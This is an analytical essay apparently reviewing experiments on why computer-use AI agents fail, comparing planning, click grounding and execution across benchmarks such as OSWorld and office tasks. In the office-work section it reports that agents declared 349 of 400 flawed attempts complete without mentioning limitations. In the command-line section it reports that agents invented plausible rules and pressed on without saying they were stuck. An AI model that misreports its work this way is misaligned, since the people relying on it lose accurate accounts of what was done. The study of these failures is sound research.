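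Tasks in unfamiliar environments are a better test. Wang and colleagues included 79 tasks on uncommon versions of Linux and unusual desktops, and another group that used less common applications. MiniMax M3 completed 10.1% of the first group and 40.2% of the second. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 60.8% and 82.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on both, at 78.5% and 76.1%. The two groups contain different tasks, but the results suggest that dependence on familiar environments varies widely between models.

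Scores have risen as clicking has improved, as we would expect if agents plan well but act badly. But models were also getting better at reading screens, writing code and reasoning, so the correlation doesn't show which improvement mattered. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ only slightly in how many tasks they complete, which suggests that better mouse control now brings limited gains among the strongest models.

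The remaining view is that planning gets worse as tasks get longer. Opus 4.8's fall from 83.4% on OSWorld to 18.5% on OSWorld 2.0, when it took one action at a time, may look like strong evidence for this. But a constant chance $p$ of getting each step right would also produce a fall, since $P(n) = p^n$. *OSWorld2.0* gives averages of about 30 tool calls for the older benchmark and 318 for the newer one, measured with Opus 4.7, so

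$$p^{30} = 0.834 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx 0.994, \qquad p^{318} \approx 0.15$$

A constant error rate would produce a score of about 15% on OSWorld 2.0. The actual score is slightly higher, at 18.5%, so the fall is no larger than expected.

This doesn't show that planning stays equally good throughout a long task. Real agents repair some mistakes, tasks vary in length, and one wrong belief can spoil many later steps. The same score could come from an agent that plans worse as the task continues but recovers often enough, or from one that plans perfectly but misclicks once in every 170 calls. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change one part of the agent while keeping the others fixed.

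## Experiments that hold the plan fixed or change the means of acting

If an agent completes four tasks in ten, its failures may come from poor plans or from unreliable clicks. A researcher can find out which by correcting one of the two, leaving the rest of the agent unchanged and running the same tasks again.

In the simplest version, a task succeeds only if the agent chooses suitable actions throughout, with probability $a$, and its clicks land where it intends, with probability $g$. If the two are independent, the success rate is

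$$S = a \times g$$

Perfect clicking makes $g = 1$, so the new success rate is an estimate of $a$. Supplying a correct plan raises $a$ but doesn't make it 1, because the agent must still choose the actions that achieve each subgoal, such as "find the store's opening hours".

If agents plan well but act badly, better clicking should help much more than a better plan. If they only recall procedures, better clicking should help little on unfamiliar tasks. If their planning gets worse as tasks get longer, neither change should be enough for them to complete the longest tasks.

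### When people do the clicking

Zheng, Gou and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on SeeAct in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024). In the automatic version, SeeAct's model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, chose each target from a list of page elements, as usual. In the other version, people read GPT-4V's description of the action and identified the element it referred to.

SeeAct completed 34 of 90 tasks on live websites (37.8%) with automatic grounding and 46 (51.1%) with human grounding. In the terms above, $a$ is about 0.51 and $g$ is about 0.74.

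SeeAct failed 56 tasks with automatic grounding and still failed 44 when a person did the grounding. Most of the failures must therefore have had another cause, such as a misread page or a poor choice of action, although the paper's title suggests that grounding was the main obstacle.

SeeAct's measured success rate depends heavily on the scoring method. With human grounding, it completed 51.1% of tasks on live websites, but on saved pages it matched Mind2Web's recordings at every step on only 13.3% of the same tasks. It often took routes that differed from the recorded ones but still worked.

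SeeAct also seems to have recovered from some of its grounding errors. On the saved pages, about 63% of steps were correct with human grounding and 38% with automatic grounding, or about 60% as many. If every additional error had made the task fail, the success rate on five-step tasks would have been only $0.6^5$, or about 8%, of the rate with human grounding. On live sites, the success rate with automatic grounding was 74% of the rate with human grounding. Part of the difference arises because a recording accepts only one route, but on a live site the agent could also detect a wrong click and try again. In one case Zheng and colleagues describe, GPT-4V identified a phone number in the wrong format and proposed an action to correct it.

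Human grounding helped more on longer tasks, as we would expect if grounding errors carry over into later steps. But even when people did the grounding, success fell as tasks got longer, from those needing at most four actions to those needing ten or more, so grounding errors can't explain that fall. The agent may have made bad choices at a constant rate, or its choices may have gotten worse. The longest group had only 18 tasks, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

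The experiment also favours the agent, because a person who knows the task can repair an ambiguous plan without meaning to. If the agent writes "click Search" on a page with two search boxes, the person will pick the sensible one. The annotators were told to identify what the model intended, but an ambiguous description leaves them to supply part of the intention. A stricter version would show the person the screenshot and the description but not the task.

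SeeAct only partly supports the view that agents plan well but act badly. Better grounding helped, but it left almost half the tasks unfinished. The experiment also tested a limited kind of planning, since GPT-4V only had to choose a good next action at each step, not follow a plan it had written earlier.

### The same planner with better aim

Experiments can also replace one grounding model with another, which avoids the help a human might give. In *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the planner. Given the task, the screen and its earlier actions, GPT-4o wrote one instruction at a time, and a small model called Jedi turned each instruction into a click.

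GPT-4o completed 5.0% of OSWorld tasks when it both chose the actions and located the click targets itself. When the 7-billion-parameter version of Jedi located the targets, with a limit of 15 steps, it completed 22.7%. On WindowsAgentArena, its success rate rose from 9.4% to 30.2%. GPT-4o had evidently been choosing many useful actions that it failed to carry out, as we would expect of an agent that plans better than it acts.

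Further gains were small, however. Raising the limit to 100 steps brought OSWorld success only to 27.0%, and the 3-billion-parameter version of Jedi did almost as well as the larger one.

Some of the gain may also come from Jedi's training on screens similar to those in the tests. The researchers collected part of its training material from screenshots of earlier agents' runs on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, the same two benchmarks they used to test it. GPT-4o still had to choose what to do on each screen.

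Grounding is also harder to separate from knowledge of the software than the experiment's design implies. The same researchers rewrote the instructions in a grounding test so that following them required no such knowledge. For example, they changed "Open the filter function for search settings" to an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Most models then found more of the targets. Some of their earlier misses had come from not knowing things like what a filter button looks like, rather than from failing to locate a button they could recognize.

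A grounding model can also hide a planner's mistakes. The researchers trained Jedi on more than 2.6 million mismatched pairs of instructions and screenshots to teach it to refuse when the target is missing, but it refused only 7.4% of impossible instructions in their test. If GPT-4o tells Jedi to click a Firefox icon that isn't on the screen, Jedi will usually click something anyway, and the failure will look like a grounding error even though the plan was wrong.

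Gou and colleagues made a similar swap with the grounding model UGround. On saved web pages, GPT-4o hit the right element 32.9% of the time with an earlier grounding model, SeeClick, and 46.8% of the time with UGround. On AndroidWorld's live phone tasks, replacing the original UGround with a later version while keeping the same planner raised success from 32.8% (38 tasks) to 44.0% (51 tasks).

One of their tests varied the plan and the grounding together. It used 500 steps from AndroidControl, with GPT-4o as the planner throughout. In one condition GPT-4o received only the overall goal. In the other it also received an instruction for the current step, such as "set the hours to 6". The table shows the percentage of correct steps.

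| Grounding model | Goal only | Goal and step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | 41.8 | 52.8 |
| UGround | 48.4 | 62.4 |

Better grounding added about 7 points without the step instruction and 10 points with it. The instruction added 11 points with the weaker grounding model and 14 with the better one. So even in 2024, deciding what to do next limited this agent at least as much as finding where to click. Each improvement also helped more when combined with the other, because a step needs both the right decision and the right click.

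Gou and colleagues read through failures of the agent with UGround and found that planning errors, in which GPT-4o gives a wrong description of the target, were the main cause on every benchmark they examined. Most often, GPT-4o accurately described a real element but chose the wrong one, possibly because it misunderstood the task or misread the screen.

### When the agent receives a correct plan

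Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, made the opposite change. They gave the agent a plan for each of 104 tasks on live websites. A language model wrote the steps of each plan from milestones that experts had marked as essential, and the researchers corrected the steps by hand. The agent carried out each step, and a separate check determined whether it had succeeded before the agent moved on.

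They first compared these human plans with plans that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote for itself. It wrote some in plain language and some in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that specifies the conditions that must hold before each action and the effects that hold after it. For example, the steps in a PDDL-style plan to find the cheapest red T-shirt are to search for "red t-shirt", filter by low price and select the top result.

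The table shows what happened to the steps of the human plans, in percent.

| Human step | Plain-language plan | PDDL plan |
|---|---|---|
| Had one matching step | 60.6 | 67.7 |
| Split into several smaller steps | 29.5 | 22.7 |
| Partly covered | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Missing | 4.2 | 2.2 |

The model left out only about one human step in 25, and most of the other mismatches were steps it had divided more finely, so the 60.6% doesn't mean that it got two fifths of its plans wrong. Its plain-language plans averaged 5.5 subgoals, compared with 3.0 for the human plans and 4.4 for PDDL.

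Nearly 30% of the steps in the plain-language plans matched nothing in the human plan. Aghzal and colleagues count these as redundant or irrelevant, though not all of them were bad planning. In a task about a video game guide, for example, one unmatched step was to try another search if the first found no suitable guide, which a careful planner might well include.

The agents failed most tasks even when given good human plans. GPT-5-nano completed 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. GPT-5-nano did only slightly worse with its own PDDL plans. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that low-level execution is the main bottleneck, which sounds like the view that agents plan well but act badly.

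"Execution" is a broad category here, though. GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page 34.2% of the time, and it repeated an action more than three times in 10.4% of its failures. When it tried to open a web address directly, the page didn't exist 32% of the time. The agents could not miss a button by a few pixels, because they read the page as text and chose among its elements.

One task asked for the current deals at Great Escape, an amusement park owned by Six Flags. The plan was to open the deals section, select the park and read off the deals. To select the park, the agent searched Google, followed a link to the deals of a different park, and then opened a page of national sites, where it tried to choose Great Escape from a menu. When that failed, it clicked the menu and tried again two more times. The subgoal was sound, but the agent did not come up with another way to reach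 it. The study classifies this as an execution failure, but under Carlsmith's condition it is a failure to replan.

The researchers also changed how the model expressed its actions. When it had to write out both the action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it picked from a numbered list of possible actions. But it tended to pick arbitrarily when it was unsure, so the list reduced invalid actions without helping the model decide what to do.

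After a failed attempt, one round of replanning substantially improved both the share of completed subgoals and overall success, though Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. The new plans resembled the human ones less, with exact matches falling from 60.6% to 56.1% for plain-language plans and from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL plans. They were nevertheless easier to carry out, as we would expect if the model was using what it had seen while exploring the site. Part of the fall in matches may be an artefact of the prompt, which told a model that kept its old plan to list only the remaining steps.

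The improvement may also come from having a second attempt, which is often enough for an agent to succeed, as it was for Zheng and colleagues' phone agents in *NaturalGAIA*. To isolate the value of the new plan, a researcher would have to compare it with a second attempt at the old one.

All three models were small and cheap, and none received the pages as images. GPT-5-nano also judged the runs, including its own. The researchers agreed with it on 41 of 50 checks of individual subgoals and 43 of 50 final verdicts. An error rate of 14% to 18% wouldn't overturn a finding that most tasks failed, but it makes small differences between plans hard to trust.

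### A stronger model with step-by-step instructions

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, which operated desktop programs through screenshots. They chose 176 tasks that mainly required following the right procedure in a program. The agent attempted each task twice, first with an instruction that stated only the desired result and then with one that also explained how to achieve it.

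One task used Audacity, an audio editor. The short instruction asked for three new audio tracks named Drums, Bass and Synth. The long one added which menu to open, where the new tracks would appear, how to rename them and which keys to press to save.

GPT-5.4 completed 59.7% of the tasks with the short instructions and 60.2% with the long ones, a difference of one task. The average share of checks it passed rose from 74.0% to 75.8%, and the time per task fell by about a fifth, from 397 to 315 seconds.

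So the agent could find most procedures by itself, but took longer. It still failed 70 tasks when given a written procedure. This is good evidence that a missing plan was not what held it back, although the one-task difference is a net figure, and the instructions could have helped on some tasks and harmed on others.

The result also casts doubt on some failure labels. Zhou and colleagues read 80 of GPT-5.4's failed runs and attributed 61.3% to "workflow execution", which includes doing things in the wrong order, skipping a confirmation and stopping too early. They describe these as cases where the agent couldn't infer the correct steps. If that were the cause, telling the agent the steps should have rescued many of these runs. The label seems to describe the agent's behavior correctly without explaining it.

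*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) tested 11 models on 169 tasks, each with a detailed and a concise instruction, and found a similar pattern. The most successful model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 63.9% of the tasks with either kind of instruction. It also had the lowest reported rate of recovery from its own mistakes. This may partly be a selection effect, since a model that makes few easy mistakes has mostly hard ones to recover from. But more detailed instructions evidently didn't make up for weak recovery.

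Weaker agents gain more from outside planning. *Agent+P* (2025) added a symbolic planner, a conventional program that searches for a sequence of steps, to several existing agents. Success rose from 24.3% to 38.6% for an agent called T3A, but only from 58.1% to 62.8% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. Planning had limited T3A, but a symbolic planner also needs a description of what each action does, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge of the app rather than better planning.

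People can supply the missing part of a plan too. *Plover* (2026) describes a system that shows the agent's plan to the user, who can edit it during the task. It reports that small, local interventions could rescue 88% of the runs the agent had failed alone, so most of each plan was usable. But the person had to notice what was wrong and know how to fix it, which may have been the hardest part, so the 88% doesn't show that the agents could nearly finish by themselves.

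### Following a given plan for a long time

Screen tasks always mix several abilities. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task that removed nearly all of them. They gave language models a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to keep carrying out the same steps.

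Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without reasoning first, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, that would mean an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

Sinha and colleagues also give the length at which a constant accuracy $p$ brings the chance of a perfect run down to $s$:

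$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model gets each step right with independent probability $p = 0.99$, its chance of completing a task without an error falls to 50% after about 69 steps. With $p = 0.999$, this takes about 693 steps. A reduction in errors too small to notice on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

However, the models' accuracy fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more mistakes, and this happened in larger models too. The models seem to have continued the pattern of errors in their earlier answers.

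Models that reasoned before answering did not, and they also completed many more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, could not complete four, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

The models in this experiment became less accurate late in the task even though they had no planning to do. This weakens one argument for the graded answer, which takes late mistakes as evidence that an agent's planning has deteriorated. Researchers who find falling accuracy in a screen agent have to rule out the same effect before they attribute the decline to planning. Because the weakness disappears when the model has room to reason, it looks like a limit on performance rather than a missing ability.

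However, keeping a running total is a very simple case of state tracking. Sinha and colleagues classify it as execution, but in a screen agent, errors in tracking state would also damage the plan. An agent also makes mistakes that change the computer, and removing errors from its record will not undo those changes.

### Office work by screen and by code

Another way to test the means of acting is to compare agents that use a browser with agents that write code. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. In one condition, agents saw only screenshots and could only click, type and scroll. They had no list of page elements and no access to the files. In the other, they had no browser and wrote code to edit the same files from the same instructions. An ordinary program then checked the saved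 files item by item and gave partial credit.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% through the screen, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. With code, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher. The main difference was cost. An attempt by Terra cost about $0.17 through the screen and $0.09 with code, while an attempt by Opus cost $2.90 through the screen and $0.94 with code.

Artificial Analysis examined where seven of the models had lost points. Five of them, including Terra, Sol, Opus and the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, lost none to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. Two tasks that required the agent to follow a drawn line accounted for all of Opus's lost points and more than 80% of Astra's, Terra's and Sol's. On the other 50 tasks, all four scored at least 99.5%.

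On short office tasks, then, difficulty with clicking no longer explains agents' failures. If these agents had still been planning well but acting badly, switching to code should have raised their scores sharply, but their scores were already close to the maximum. They scored 98% with both clicking and code, which they could not have done with bad plans.

Recall of familiar procedures could explain part of this, since few programs appear in more tutorials than Excel and Word. The tasks also came with clear instructions, and most allowed 120 turns. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder, such as removing shortcuts and adding more of what had caused failures, but found no fair version that separated the top models by how well they used the browser. It also built 25 longer banking tasks with a median of ten source files. Using code on these tasks cost about 80% less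 than using the browser for Terra and 90% less for GPT-6 Luna.

Switching from screen to code changed how the agent reads as well as how it acts, because code can read a cell's exact contents from the file. Since misreading caused most of the losses, the 2 or 3 extra points may come more from better reading than from better control.

The agents were much worse at detecting errors in their own work. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported 349 (87%) as done without mentioning any limitations. The prompt told agents to finish once they believed the work was complete, so many of these reports may have been honest mistakes. An agent that misreads 185 as 186, for example, will write a wrong total and have no reason to doubt it. Such reports are still no use to the people who rely on them, and a good plan could include checking results against the source.

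### The same goal with a limited set of commands

The main experiment by Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of operating software on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, including a 3D design tool, a video editor and a music notation program. Some agents used the graphical user interface (GUI), with screenshots, mouse and keyboard, while others used a command-line interface (CLI). The CLI agents were at a disadvantage because they could use only a prepared set of commands for each program and could not write code to edit the files directly. Both groups had the same goals, starting files and checks.

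Three models worked both ways. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which they passed every check.

| Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1 | 25.2 |

GPT-5.5, which worked only through commands, did better than the others, at 48.2%.

GPT-5.4 scored more than twice as high with a mouse as with commands, probably because the commands were incomplete rather than because it planned better with a mouse. Only 37.6% of the conditions that the tests checked could be met using the commands. When the researchers had GPT-5.5 add the missing commands, its own score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They treat the higher score as an upper limit because GPT-5.5 could consult the checking scripts while writing the commands, and so knew exactly what the tests would require.

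Agents with commands did better on some tasks, and agents with a screen did better on others. One task required a diagram with four named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. Every agent with commands completed it, since a single command could add a labelled shape, while every agent with a screen failed. In the runs the researchers describe, the screen agents ran out of steps with only part of the diagram drawn. Another task required four chapter labels in a sound recording. Every agent with a screen completed it, but every agent with commands failed because the commands did not reliably create labels.

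Since the goals were identical, failures like these give little evidence about whether the agents could plan. The screen agents had worked out what the diagram needed but were building it too slowly. This fits the view that the means of acting keep a sound plan from succeeding, as long as "acting badly" includes running out of time.

Some of the command failures still count against the agents. When they couldn't tell from the commands how a program behaved, they often invented a plausible rule and went ahead. A careful person with the wrong tools would also be stuck, but would say so. Even with commands that covered everything the tests checked, GPT-5.5 failed three tasks in ten. Its score on spreadsheets fell from 47.2% to 41.7%, so missing commands had not been the problem there.

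The two comparisons of screen and code are consistent. Agents using unrestricted code matched or slightly beat those using the screen on office files, while agents limited to an incomplete set of commands did much worse than those using the screen on specialised programs.

### Abilities that a model has and does not use

A model may be able to do every part of a task and still not complete it. For example, it might stop after reading three of ten documents, although it could read the others just as well. Better tools or a better plan won't help with this.

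*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Everitt and colleagues, tries to measure goal-directedness, which it defines as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The researchers object to using task success as the measure because it mostly reflects what a model is able to do. By their definition, a weak model that tries everything it can is more goal-directed than a strong one that gives up early.

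They use tasks that require gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan, and they test each model on these parts separately through subtasks. They use the subtask results to estimate how well the model would do on the whole task if it made full use of its abilities, and compare this with how well it actually does.

A simplified example shows the reasoning. Suppose an agent finds the right cell 98% of the time, enters a number correctly 99% of the time and saves the file 97% of the time when asked to do each separately. If the pieces are independent, it should complete the whole task

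$$0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.97 \approx 0.94$$

of the time. If it completes only 70%, then 24 percentage points of failure come from something that the separate tests did not find.

Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested fell short in this way and were not fully goal-directed. These were language models, not agents that operate a screen, but the result matters for the three answers because it suggests a cause of failure that neither better aim nor a better plan would remove. In Carlsmith's terms, such a model can plan, but its plans do not fully drive what it does.

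Another possible explanation for the shortfall is that combining the steps is itself an ability. An agent that can find, enter and save may still lose its place when it has to do all three. Testing each step separately would miss this, and a researcher could mistake inability for unwillingness. To reduce that risk, the researcher could also test separately whether the agent can keep track of its progress.

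The method suits the 349 office attempts that agents wrongly reported as done. A tester could hand each finished file back to the agent and ask it to compare every value with the source. If the agent finds its error, it was able to check its work but didn't, whereas if it misreads the same value again, it lacked the ability. Artificial Analysis found that for four models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt, which makes inability the more likely explanation for those. For the remaining losses, the same model got the item right at least once.
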